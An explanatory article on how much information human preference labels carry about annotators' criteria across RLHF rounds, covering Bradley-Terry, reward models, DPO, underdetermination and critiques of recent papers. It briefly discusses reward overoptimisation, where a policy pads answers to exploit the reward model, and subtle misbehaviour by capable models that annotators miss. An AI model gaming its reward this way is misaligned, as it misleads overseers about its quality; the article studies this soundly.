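# Information loss across rounds of human feedback in preference-based training

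## How rounds of human choices train a model

Preference-based training uses people's choices between an AI model's outputs to adjust the model. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A large language model first learns to predict which words come next in a huge body of human text. This gives it broad abilities but no particular tendency to be helpful or truthful. Developers usually train it next on example answers. They then show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls RLHF currently the dominant technique for aligning language models with human goals. Part of its appeal is that judging answers is easier than writing them. Lambert points out in his lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that people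 can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they can write it themselves.

Annotators are the people who choose between answers. An annotator's criteria are the considerations she uses to judge one answer better than another, and the weight she gives to each. Developers usually collect choices more than once. In each round, they sample outputs from the model, select or label them, and train on the result.

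### One comparison, from prompt to policy

An annotator might score each answer by adding 2 points if it is correct, 1 point if it is clear and 0.5 points if it is brief.

A user asks why some years have an extra day, and the model produces two answers. Answer A gives the right reason, that the Earth takes about 365 and a quarter days to orbit the Sun, but the sentence is hard to follow. Answer B is easy to read but wrongly attributes the leap day to the slowing of the Earth's spin. A gets 2 points and B gets 1. The answers are the same length, so brevity doesn't affect the scores.

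She will not pick A every time. The usual way to turn her scores into probabilities is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap, which papers write as $\sigma(r_A-r_B)$. Her gap is 1, so she prefers the correct but unclear answer about 73% of the time. If two answers differ only in correctness, the gap is 2 and the figure is 88%. If they differ only in brevity, the gap is 0.5 and the figure is 62%. With no gap, it is 50%. Adding ten points to both answers would not change these percentages. Chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that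 one beats the other.

Suppose she picks A. The preference label, the record that goes into the dataset, usually contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one. It does not include her points.

Before training, developers filter the pairs. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), an early account of the method from the AI company Anthropic, describes letting annotators mark how strongly they preferred an answer. The researchers dropped every comparison at the weakest grade and treated the rest as plain choices of equal weight. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Meta on the models behind its chat characters, describes filtering pairs by constraints such as the difference in length and in the number of emoji, so that the next stage would not rely on surface features.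 The leap-year pair would pass a length filter, but the filter would remove pairs of very different length, where her half-point for brevity would show most plainly.

A training run generates far more answers than she could read, so developers build a stand-in for her. This is the reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and puts out a single score. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier open chat model, describes the common construction: take the language model itself and replace its last layer, the one that predicts words, with one that produces a number. Training then minimises

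$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

over all the pairs. If the reward model scores A and B equally, the loss on this pair is 0.69. If it scores A one point higher, the loss falls to 0.31, and if it scores B one point higher, the loss is 1.31. A single label therefore only pushes the two scores apart. Over many similar pairs, the 27% of choices that go to the clear, wrong answer pull them back together, and the fit settles where the gap matches the frequencies. A split of 73 to 27 corresponds to a gap of 1, because the natural logarithm of 73/27 is about 1. In this way a reward model could in principle recover the spacing of her scores from nothing but choices, given enough of them and given that she really chooses as Bradley and Terry assumed.

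Now the language model comes back in. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning it is the policy, a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts probability towards the high scorers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective, which is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty:

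$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model from which training started. The penalty keeps the policy's outputs close to those on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety in the answers. Without the penalty, the score can keep rising while true quality falls, which researchers call reward overoptimisation.

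The penalty term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over outputs produced by the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's new and old probability. If the model at first gives A and B half the time each, and after training gives A 88% of the time, the divergence is $0.88\log_2(0.88/0.5) + 0.12\log_2(0.12/0.5)$, or about 0.47 bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Papers on training mostly use natural logarithms, which give 0.33 for the same divergence.

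The size of $\beta$ strongly affects how often the trained model gives each answer. The optimal policy under this objective multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the total is 1. Suppose the old probabilities are again fifty-fifty and the reward model gives our annotator's exact scores. With $\beta$ at 1, the optimal policy produces the correct, unclear answer 73% of the time, just as often as she would choose it. At 0.5 the share is 88%, and at 0.1 it is above 99.9%. Her criteria are the same in all three cases, and only the developer's choice of $\beta$ changes the result. In practice the constants are small. *Llama 2* gives 0.01 or 0.005, depending on the size of the model. Bai and colleagues used 0.001 and thought that the penalty might not be needed at all. A real training run may not reach the optimum, so its length also affects the proportions.

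The updated policy then writes new answers, and these are the raw material of the next round.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the best policy to express the reward in terms of that policy. The reward of an answer equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of its probability under the best policy divided by its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so this extra term cancels, leaving a loss that can be applied directly to the policy. Minimising this loss raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the starting model and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger updates for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong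 order. In their tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning. Both methods make the same assumption about how people choose, and $\beta$ has the same role in each.

### Entropy and mutual information

Bits also measure uncertainty. The entropy of a choice is the average information gained by learning its outcome, $-\sum p \log_2 p$ over the possible outcomes. It is 0 bits for a coin with two heads and 1 bit for a fair coin. Our annotator's choice in the leap-year pair, at 73 to 27, has an entropy of 0.84 bits, so it is only somewhat predictable.

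Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a developer knows that either our annotator or a colleague labelled the pair, with equal probability. The colleague swaps two of the annotator's weights, giving 1 point for correctness and 2 for clarity, and therefore picks A only 27% of the time. If the developer doesn't know who labelled the pair, A and B are equally likely to be chosen, so the choice has 1 bit of entropy. Knowing who labelled it reduces the entropy to 0.84 bits, so the mutual information between the annotator and the label is 0.16 bits. The measure is symmetric, so a developer who sees only the label learns, on average, the same 0.16 bits about who chose it, which is about a sixth of the 1 bit needed to identify the labeller.

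### Two kinds of round

The word "round" covers two procedures that differ in what they can teach the model about people.

In a second round, the developer shows the new outputs to annotators and collects new labels. If the first round has made nearly every answer correct, most pairs in the second will differ in clarity or length. Our annotator's choices will then begin to depend on criteria that correctness previously outweighed, so her labels will add new information about her to the dataset.

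Some rounds collect no new human choices. The model writes several answers to each prompt, the existing reward model or a fixed rule picks the best, and the model trains on those. This can improve the outputs a good deal, but the selection draws only on labels from earlier rounds. If those labels contain little information about whether the rater prefers brevity, further rounds of selection cannot add it.

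Both kinds can occur in the making of a single model, which is one reason people confuse them. *Llama 2* describes annotators who supplied new comparisons every week. It also describes rejection sampling, in which the team drew several answers from the latest model, kept the one that the reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned on it. For a time, each version trained only on answers selected from the previous version. Capabilities declined, and the third version was worse than earlier ones at composing rhyming lines. Meta's team then added the best samples from all earlier versions to the training data and reported, without giving figures, that this dealt with the problem.

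### How repeated collection began

Researchers collected human choices repeatedly during training before the method was used for chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and players of Atari games on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. A typical comparison took a contractor three to five seconds, and 900 comparisons were enough to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips. The researchers gathered choices throughout training, as the behaviour changed. They also tried gathering them only at the start, using simulated choices computed from the game's true score. In the table-tennis game Pong, the reward model trained this way sometimes captured only part of the goal, so the player learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to very long rallies.

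Bai and colleagues applied the idea to language models. Their reward model was less reliable at high scores, and they suspected that it had seen too few very good answers. So they trained the best policy they could, had annotators compare its outputs, retrained the reward model and then the policy, and repeated this roughly once a week for about five weeks. The weekly rounds added 22,000 comparisons on helpfulness to the existing 96,000. They also compared two policies trained on equal amounts of data. One learned from about 44,000 comparisons of the original model's answers, and the other from an even mixture of those, comparisons of rejection-sampled answers, and comparisons from the weekly rounds. Annotators clearly preferred the second policy. Because the mixture included rejection-sampled answers as well as the weekly rounds, the test shows the value of comparisons from better models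 generally, and only part of the gain can be credited to the weekly rounds.

In 2023 the *Llama 2* team did the same on a larger scale, using about 1.4 million comparisons that Meta collected itself and training five successive versions of the chat model. The team's stated reason was that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy once the policy's outputs no longer resemble those the reward model was trained on. Meta's annotators chose according to written guidelines, with helpfulness and safety labelled separately, whereas Anthropic's mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

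### Human preference data today

Practices vary across developers' recent reports. Nie and colleagues describe repeating the full cycle in industry for 15 versions of a model between January 2024 and September 2025, with the preferences of trained annotators as the main reward signal. For each version, they consolidated new data, trained Bradley-Terry reward models, and updated the chat model by fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Annotators ranked answers by how engaging they were, and also answered more specific questions that changed with the product. User signals, such as giving a thumbs-up or continuing to chat, played only a supporting role because the team found them noisy.

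Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), by contrast, commissioned no new human annotation for the general-purpose model described in *Rufus-Air*, a report from Amazon. Four of their eight training stages reward things that a program can check, such as a correct sum or working code. RLHF comes last and is kept brief because its reward is the easiest for a policy to exploit, but it still raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing test from 38.6% to 53%. Any human judgement at that stage came from public data and components that others had released. The contrast fits Lambert's account, in which developers turn to preferences where there is no right answer to check against, as with a poem or a tone of voice.

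Nobody outside the companies can tell how common each practice is. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documentation, described how the Llama 2 team used its preference data but found no related information in the follow-up work. Lambert writes that very few open models are released with their human preference data and an account of how it was collected. Lambert adds that outsiders cannot check whether a trained model reflects its annotators' instructions, because industrial RLHF is closed.

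Even if every record were open, it would not be simple to check which of our annotator's three criteria the final model follows, and in what proportion. She judged by all three but left only a list of choices. A filter removed some of those choices, and the rest were used to train a reward model that gives each response a single score. A constant she never saw set how strongly the model was optimized for that score, and she may or may not have been consulted again in later rounds.

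## How much one preference label can say about the criteria behind it

A preference label has two possible values, A or B, so it can carry at most 1 bit of information about the annotator's criteria. It carries the full bit only if the developer beforehand considers the criteria equally likely to favour either answer, and the annotator never makes a mistake in applying them.

Annotators do slip. The flip rate, $e$, is the share of labels that name the answer the annotator's own criteria would reject. For a developer who starts out undecided between A and B, a label carries

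$$1 - H(e), \qquad H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

bits about which answer her criteria favour, and fewer if the developer already leans one way. $H(e)$ is the uncertainty that remains after reading the label. With no slips the label carries 1 bit. At a flip rate of one half it carries nothing, because she might as well toss a coin. In the leap-year pair our annotator chooses the clear, wrong answer 27% of the time, so her flip rate on that pair is 0.27 and her label carries 0.16 bits.

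### Converting agreement into bits

Developers cannot observe a flip rate directly, because they never see the criteria. They can observe how often two annotators choose the same answer. Suppose both annotators judge by one standard and err independently, each at rate $e$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate $a$ is

$$a = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad e = \frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

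If two annotators agree on 73% of pairs, the flip rate is about 0.16 and each label carries 0.36 bits of information. If they agree on 63%, the flip rate is about 0.25 and each label carries 0.20 bits, a little over half as much.

| Agreement | Flip rate | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| 73% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 63% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |

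These figures depend on all of the assumptions. If the two annotators weigh the criteria differently, some of their disagreements are not errors, and each label carries more information about its own annotator's criteria than the table shows. If they make the same mistakes, for example because both pick the longer answer when tired, they will agree on those mistakes, and the table will overstate how much information each label carries.

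The assumption that errors fall evenly over all pairs is easy to overlook. Suppose instead that annotators never err on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the other 54%. They still agree on 73% of all pairs, since random choices match half the time. A developer who could tell the two groups apart would get one bit per label from the first and none from the second, an average of 0.46 bits. A developer who could not would face an overall flip rate of 0.27 and get 0.16 bits per label. An agreement rate of 73% is therefore compatible with anything from 0.16 to 0.46 bits per label, even if the annotators share a standard and err independently.

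### Bits about the answer and bits about the weights

A label usually carries less information about how much weight an annotator gives each of her criteria than about which of the two answers those criteria favour.

Suppose one answer in a pair is both correct and clear and the other is neither. Our annotator, who gives 2 points for correctness and 1 for clarity, sees a gap of 3 and picks the better answer 95% of the time. Her label is very reliable, but it carries no information about which weights produced it, because the colleague who swaps the two weights also sees a gap of 3 and picks the same answer 95% of the time. Her label on the leap-year pair, where she is much less consistent, carries 0.16 bits about the weights.

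A label can also look informative because it is hard to predict. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that the entropy of a label is different from its information about the reward: a coin toss has 1 bit of entropy and no content. Xing models the annotator as someone who spends limited attention on each pair. The logarithm of the odds that she picks A over B is

$$d + b\,\Delta$$

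where $\Delta$ is the gap in score she would find after careful thought, $b$ is the attention she gives this pair, and $d$ is a default, such as a habit of picking whichever answer comes first. Economists' theory of rational inattention, in which people trade the benefit of thinking harder against its cost, motivates the formula, though Xing does not claim to derive it from the theory in general.

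In this model, a split close to 50–50 can arise because the answers are close in value or because one is much better for a reason that is hard to see. Suppose an answer contains an error worth 2 points, buried in a calculation that would take ten minutes to check, and the annotator gives it a tenth of her full attention. She will pick the sound answer 55% of the time, just as she would if she studied two answers carefully and found them 0.2 points apart. The Bradley-Terry model treats both cases as a small gap. Xing considers the hidden fault the dangerous case, because subtle misbehaviour by a capable model would look like this.

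### What more labels can do

Many weak labels can together provide strong evidence. Suppose a developer wants to know whether our annotator or her colleague labelled a batch of pairs like the leap-year one. Each label shifts the odds by a factor of about 2.7 towards one of them. Some labels shift the odds the wrong way, and on average it takes about ten to reach odds of 100 to 1. For small gaps, Xing gives the general rule that the number of labels needed to find out which answer is better grows in proportion to $1/(b\Delta)^2$. An annotator who is a tenth as attentive therefore has to supply about a hundred times as many labels, and no number is enough if she is not attentive at all.

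The benefit to the trained policy grows much more slowly than the pile of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much true reward a policy can gain from $M$ comparisons if its KL divergence from the starting model may not exceed $K$. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}.$$

The logarithm appears because excellent answers are rare. The model draws each possible answer's true reward independently from the same bell curve. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and provide no evidence about the rest. The best of $N$ draws from a bell curve is, on average, at most $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises this limit by only about 41%, and doubling the limit for a thousand comparisons would take around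 a trillion. The same law holds for labels with Bradley-Terry noise.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, which stood in for human annotators and labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels, and the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. However, the theory behind the formula treats rewards as independent, so it contains no criteria to learn. Finding out that the annotator liked one brief answer gives no information about the next. Real reward models do generalise from one brief answer to another, so the close fit is good evidence of diminishing returns but weak evidence about why they occur or how well a reward model recovers somebody's weights.

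### Questions that no number of labels can settle

Suppose that in every labelled pair the correct answer is also the clearer one. Our annotator gives correctness a weight of 2 and clarity a weight of 1, while her colleague's weights are 1 and 2. Both sets of weights add up to 3, so the two annotators make the same choices at the same rates on every pair. With a million labels, we could estimate the sum very precisely but still not know how it is split between the two criteria. Weights of 3 and 0 would fit just as well, and so would 5 and −2, where the negative weight means the annotator dislikes clarity.

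If the score is a weighted sum of features, the label depends only on the dot product of the weights and the difference in features between the two answers. In this dataset, every difference is a multiple of $(1, 1)$. Changing the weights from $(2, 1)$ to $(1, 2)$ adds $(-1, 1)$, whose dot product with $(1, 1)$ is zero, so the change doesn't affect the labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the subject, gives the general rule that pairwise comparisons can identify the weights of such models only in directions that affect differences in reward.

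This is underdetermination, which people easily confuse with low capacity. When a label has low capacity because it is noisy, collecting more labels on the same pair helps. When the data underdetermine the criteria, the developer needs different pairs, ones on which the possible criteria favor different answers. Ten labels on pairs like the leap-year one would better distinguish our annotator's criteria from her colleague's than a million labels on pairs where the more correct answer is also the clearer one.

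Xing describes another error that more data cannot fix. For example, three answers might be worth 2, 1 and 0 points. The best answer's advantage is hard to see, so annotators prefer it to each of the others only 55 times in 100. The worst answer's fault is obvious next to the middle one, so they prefer the middle answer 73 times in 100. If each pair is compared 100 times, the best answer wins 110 of its 200 comparisons, the middle one wins 118 (45 + 73), and the worst wins 72. When every pair occurs equally often, fitted Bradley-Terry scores follow the number of wins, so the reward model ranks the middle answer first, even though a majority preferred the best answer in both of its pairings. Xing also proves that choices alone cannot in general separate reward, attention and default tendencies.

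Some real votes show the inconsistency that this account predicts. Xing analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from different language models, and found cycles larger than sampling noise would produce. A single score per model cannot reproduce these cycles. Limited attention could explain them, but so could differences in taste, since the votes came from many people. Recording response times may partly remedy the problem. In a second dataset, of perceptual judgements, response times carried information about the size of the gap that individual choices did not.

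### Length, and what InfoRM attempted

Many features in preference datasets are correlated, and length is the standard example. Annotators often like detailed answers, which tend to be long, but the label doesn't record that they chose an answer for its detail. If length predicts their choices, a reward model that scores length will have a low loss.

The mistake does little damage while the two features remain correlated. It becomes serious when a policy is trained to maximize the score, because the policy can then earn reward by padding its answers.

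Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, tried to solve this by restricting how much the reward model can retain about each answer. Their network compresses the prompt and answer into a short list of numbers, adds random noise, and computes the score from the noisy list. Training improves the prediction of labels, as usual, but it also charges the network for every bit of detail it carries through the noise. With $X$ for the text, $S$ for the compressed list and $Y$ for the label, the objective is to maximise

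$$I(S;Y) - \lambda\, I(X;S \mid Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $\lambda$ sets the price. The first term is what the list contains about the label. The second is whatever else it contains about the text. This is an information bottleneck, and the idea is that a feature has to earn its place by predicting choices.

In simulations, Miao and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of people and, in one version, deliberately mislabelled 25% of the pairs. Training against an ordinary reward model led to reward overoptimisation. With InfoRM, the reward model's score and the gold score both kept rising. They also trained on real human choices and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting policies. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 judged the InfoRM policy better in 54.5% of cases and the ordinary policy better in 12%, with ties in the rest. The figures were 49% and 19.5% when the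 ordinary policy was trained with a KL penalty. The InfoRM policies also wrote shorter answers on about a dozen datasets.

On held-out helpfulness comparisons, the ordinary reward model matched the human choice 73.6% of the time and InfoRM 73.7%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the ordinary model scored 40.6% and InfoRM 46.9%. Two reward models can therefore fit the annotators' choices almost equally well and still differ on other kinds of data, as we would expect if those choices don't fully determine the criteria behind them.

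But the bottleneck cannot remove underdetermination, because it discards only features that do little to predict labels, and length does predict them. If length and detail always went together, the objective would not favor keeping detail over length, and the network might well keep length, which takes fewer bits to represent. InfoRM's shorter answers suggest that length and detail were separable enough in its data for the compression to help, but they don't show that the reward model recovered the annotators' criteria.

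### The argument that every round must lose information

These limits suggest a pessimistic argument that a model must lose information about the annotator's criteria with each round of training. The model gets all of this information from labels, processing data cannot add information about whatever produced the data, and each round is another processing step.

The claim about processing is a theorem called the data-processing inequality. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$. For example, if a clerk copies our annotator's labels on leap-year pairs and gets one in ten wrong, the flip rate rises from 0.27 to 0.32, and the information in each label falls from 0.16 bits to 0.10. If a second clerk copies the copy with the same error rate, it falls to 0.06 bits. No analysis of the last copy alone can recover the original 0.16 bits.

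The data processing inequality is weaker than the argument requires. Even if every premise were true, it would show only that information about the criteria cannot grow from one stage to the next, not that it must shrink or how fast. A stage that copies its input without error, for example, loses no information. The inequality also applies only where each stage works from the previous stage alone, and a developer who keeps the original labels can train on them again.

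The claim that each round is merely more processing fails when a round collects new labels. These come from the annotator herself, so her criteria affect the dataset a second time. One label on a leap-year pair carries 0.16 bits about whether she or her colleague made the choice, and two labels together carry 0.29. (The total is less than double because the labels partly repeat each other.) The general rule, for criteria $C$ and two batches of labels $L_1$ and $L_2$, is

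$$I(C; L_1, L_2) = I(C;L_1) + I(C;L_2 \mid L_1)$$

and the last term is never negative. A new round can do better still if it includes pairs that separate features which always went together before. For rounds that only select from the policy's outputs, the third premise holds unless something else informs the selection.

Besides labels, the model usually learns about annotators' criteria from pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses text full of people's praise, complaints, corrections and explanations. Suppose this makes it 90% likely, before any labelling, that an annotator puts correctness above clarity. The remaining uncertainty on that question is then 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit if either order were equally likely. Pretraining also lets the model apply each label to more answers. *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) represents a reward model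 as a network in which some links between answers come from human comparisons and others from similarities that the model learned in pretraining. A choice between two explanations of leap years then also affects how the model scores explanations of eclipses.

However, pretraining teaches a model about people in general, and no text on the internet records that our annotator gives half a point for brevity. Where the labels leave a question open, the model will follow whatever pretraining favours, whether or not that is right for this annotator.

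Running code or checking a sum shows whether an answer is correct, but not how much the annotator cares about correctness. It can still make her existing labels more informative. If a test shows that she chose a readable program that fails over an ugly one that runs, the developer learns something about how she weighs readability against correctness that the label alone did not contain.

Qiu and colleagues also prove a result that counts against the bleak argument. They assume that the reward model's uncertainty about the gap between any two answers shrinks to zero as the data grow, and that policy training reaches the exact optimum of its objective, which includes a term that preserves variety in the answers. Under those conditions, the reward model's gaps converge to the human ones and the policy's distribution converges to the one that human preferences define, so loss is not inevitable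 in principle. But the first assumption is false for the dataset in which correct answers are always clear. Their theory also assumes that annotators report on a continuous scale how strongly they prefer an answer, whereas ordinary labels record only which answer won.

### Cao's lower bound

Two recent papers try to formalize the intuition of a human bottleneck as a theorem. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) describes feedback as a signal that passes through two stages, first from what a person wants to an internal judgement, then from that judgement to observable feedback. By the data-processing inequality, the feedback cannot contain more information about what the person wants than the narrower stage can transmit, a limit Cao calls the capacity, $C$.

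Cao then applies Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing from limited information. Suppose there are $M$ equally likely targets and the learner must identify the right one. In bits, the chance of error is at least

$$1 - \frac{C + 1}{\log_2 M}.$$

With 1,024 possible sets of weights, $\log_2 M$ is 10. A label that carries 0.36 bits leaves an error rate of at least 86%. The formula does not include the number of labels in the dataset, and Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot lower the risk below this bound if capacity and the complexity of values stay fixed.

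The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion does not apply to an annotator who labels many pairs. In Cao's definition the learner acts on a single piece of feedback. When a dataset does appear, later in the paper, each label comes with its own freshly drawn target. A thousand labels therefore concern a thousand unrelated targets, as if a thousand people with nothing in common had each labelled one pair. That is why the number drops out. If one annotator with stable criteria supplies $n$ labels, the information available can grow to as much as $nC$. At 0.36 bits each, 25 labels are enough to bring the bound down to zero, after which it rules nothing out. (Identifying her weights may well take more than 25, but the formula no longer gives a reason to think it impossible.)

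If a developer writes a page of guidelines and the annotators judge by that page alone, their labels contain no more information about the developer's values than the page does, however many labels they produce. Cao's two stages could describe this case if the first ran once and the second many times, but the paper, which reports no experiments, assumes that both run independently for every sample.

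The dependence on $\log M$ remains. Finer distinctions between possible sets of criteria require more information in total, and a developer needs a source for it.

### Rodriguez Dominguez's error floor

*Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) makes the stronger claim that a model trained on human supervision keeps some error that neither scale nor more data can remove whenever that supervision is the only source of information about the true target and does not fully determine it.

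The main theorem assumes what it concludes. One of its assumptions is that the models which best fit the human signal do worse on the true target than the best available model, by a gap greater than zero. The theorem states that a perfectly trained model will have an error at least as large as this gap. The proof adds only that training reaches the best fit to the human signal. It does not show that incomplete supervision produces the gap, and often incomplete supervision produces none. For example, labels with a flip rate of 0.27 are incomplete in this sense, but if the flips are equally likely in both directions on every pair, the best predictor of the labels picks the same answers as the best predictor of the annotator's criteria. So annotation noise need not create an error floor, although Rodriguez Dominguez lists it as one of the floor's three components.

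An information-theoretic version uses rate–distortion theory, which gives the fewest bits, $R(D)$, needed to describe something with average error $D$. For a question with two equally likely answers, $R(D) = 1 - H(D)$. A label that carries 0.36 bits therefore allows an error rate no lower than 16%, which is the annotator's flip rate. But taking the majority of three independent labels on the same pair lowers the error to about 7%. The floor depends on the information in the whole dataset, which the theorem assumes is too little. The derivation also assumes that the model's answer depends on the target only through the trained parameters. But the model also receives the prompt, and if it can already add, it can get a sum right without any labels.

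The theorem about RLHF itself is false as stated. According to the theorem, if a bias is added to each policy's true value and is not the same for all policies, the policy that maximises the biased value must be worse than the true best. Suppose the true values are 2 for the correct leap-year answer and 1 for the clear one, and a bias adds half a point to the correct answer only. The bias is not constant, but the correct answer still ranks highest. A bias proportional to the true value also never changes which policy ranks highest. The proof wrongly extends an equality between the biases of two optimal policies to every policy.

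Two of the other results are sound in substance. If two different targets produce the same distribution of labels, no method can distinguish them using labels alone. If two outputs look the same to the supervisor but differ in value, a predictor given only the information the supervisor has must be wrong about the value of at least one. Both results describe underdetermination and hold regardless of the number of rounds.

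The experiments give the general claim little support. Rodriguez Dominguez trained three small reward models on 1,000 pairs from a public preference dataset and tested them on 300 more. With human labels alone, the models ranked 39.9%, 43.3% and 44.1% of the test pairs correctly, where random guessing would get 50%. The best mixtures of human labels with a score from another language model reached 45.8%, 44.0% and 46.5%, also below chance. Reversing the answers of a model that is reliably wrong would make it better than chance, so these results point to a fault in training or scoring, though the paper does not give enough detail to tell which. Flipping 40% of the training labels lowered the smallest model's accuracy only from 39.9% to 38.9%, which suggests that it had learned little from the labels.

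Human-only accuracy rose with more data. For the largest of the three models, it went from 34.9% with 2,000 pairs to 45.7% with 16,000 and was still rising at the end, so there is no evidence of a floor. Human labels beat the mixed signal in 4 of the 12 comparisons in the paper's table, by up to 1.6 percentage points, although the paper states that the mixed signal matched or beat human labels at every size. In a synthetic test where the true reward was known, accuracy stayed between 49% and 51% whatever the mixture.

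A test on school mathematics problems gave more sensible results. The human-only reward model picked the correct solution over an incorrect one 69.6% of the time, and accuracy rose to 100% as the weight moved to a second signal, which compared each solution with the answer key. The test's design therefore guaranteed the perfect score.

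## Mistaken and unstable labels

The flip rate counts every label that goes against an annotator's criteria, whatever the reason. The reason matters because some wrong labels cancel out over a large dataset, while others accumulate.

Suppose our annotator reads the leap-year pair, prefers the correct answer, but presses the wrong button. This is a random slip that favours no particular feature, and she would fix it if someone showed it to her. Another day, she presses the button she intends, but she gives clarity more weight than usual and picks the clear, wrong answer. If someone asked her again later, she might pick the correct one. It is hard to call either choice an error, but she would not reliably repeat either.

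Another annotator mistakes length for thoroughness, so whenever he is unsure he picks the longer answer, week after week. This is a systematic error because it biases his labels towards a feature his criteria don't reward. The habit differs from a criterion only in that he would disown it if somebody pointed it out. If an annotator would defend her preference for long answers, it is one of her criteria.

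### Asking the same person twice

A developer can look for unstable choices by showing an annotator a pair she has already judged. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Participants judged pairs of chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. In each pair, one answer drew on stored facts about the participant and the other did not. Ten participants judged 75 comparisons again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices.

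They preferred the same answer again in 51 of the 75 cases (68.0%). They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called one answer "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better". The latter rate is not far from the 50% expected by chance.

The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the overall figure is wide, from about 57% to 77%. The intervals for the two grades of preference are 60% to 84% and 41% to 74%, so the difference between the grades could be due to chance. The real uncertainty is larger than these intervals suggest, because ten people supplied all the comparisons and one erratic person could account for many of the mismatches.

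Some features of the design probably raised the agreement and others lowered it. The researchers used a language model to pick pairs whose answers differed a good deal, and a few participants may have remembered their first choice. But the scale included "about the same", so some of the 24 mismatches may be changes to a tie rather than reversals. The task was also unusual because it concerned a matter of taste, how much a chatbot should bring up a user's age or hobbies. People may well be more consistent when judging whether a sum is right.

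### The best possible accuracy

Repeat agreement limits how well any reward model can predict an annotator's labels. Suppose that an annotator picks her more usual answer with the same probability on every pair, and independently each time. Then the formula that converted agreement between two annotators into a flip rate also works for one person on two days. A repeat agreement of 68% gives a flip rate of $(1-\sqrt{2(0.68)-1})/2 = 0.2$, so she picks her usual answer 80% of the time. No reward model can be expected to match more than 80% of her labels, because the best it can do is always predict her usual answer.

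The figure of 80% assumes that all pairs are equally unstable, which is the most favourable case. Suppose she always repeats her choice on 36% of pairs and chooses at random with equal odds on the other 64%, which also gives a repeat agreement of 68%. The best prediction is then right on all of the first group and half of the second, or 68% overall. A repeat agreement of 68% therefore implies a ceiling between 68% and 80%, depending on how unevenly the instability is spread across pairs. Sampling error widens this range. Even if all pairs are equally unstable, the interval of 57% to 77% for repeat agreement corresponds to ceilings from 68% to 87%.

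This kind of ceiling helps in interpreting published accuracies. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained and tested its reward model only on strong preferences, because slight ones were so inconsistent. The model correctly predicted 72.8% of the choices of people not seen in training, compared with 59.6% for a language model acting as judge. A repeat agreement of 73.9% implies a ceiling of about 85% on strong-preference pairs, so the model seems to have room for improvement. But at the lower end of the interval the ceiling is 72%, which the model has already reached. Forty-six repeated comparisons are too few to tell which ceiling is closer to the truth.

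The ceiling limits how often a reward model can match a single label, not how much it can learn about the annotator. If a developer collected five labels on every test pair and took the majority, the same reward model that scored 80% against single labels would score 94%. A high ceiling also does not prove that the labels are right. The annotator who always picks the longer answer agrees with himself perfectly, and a reward model could predict his choices perfectly too.

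### Labels without a settled preference

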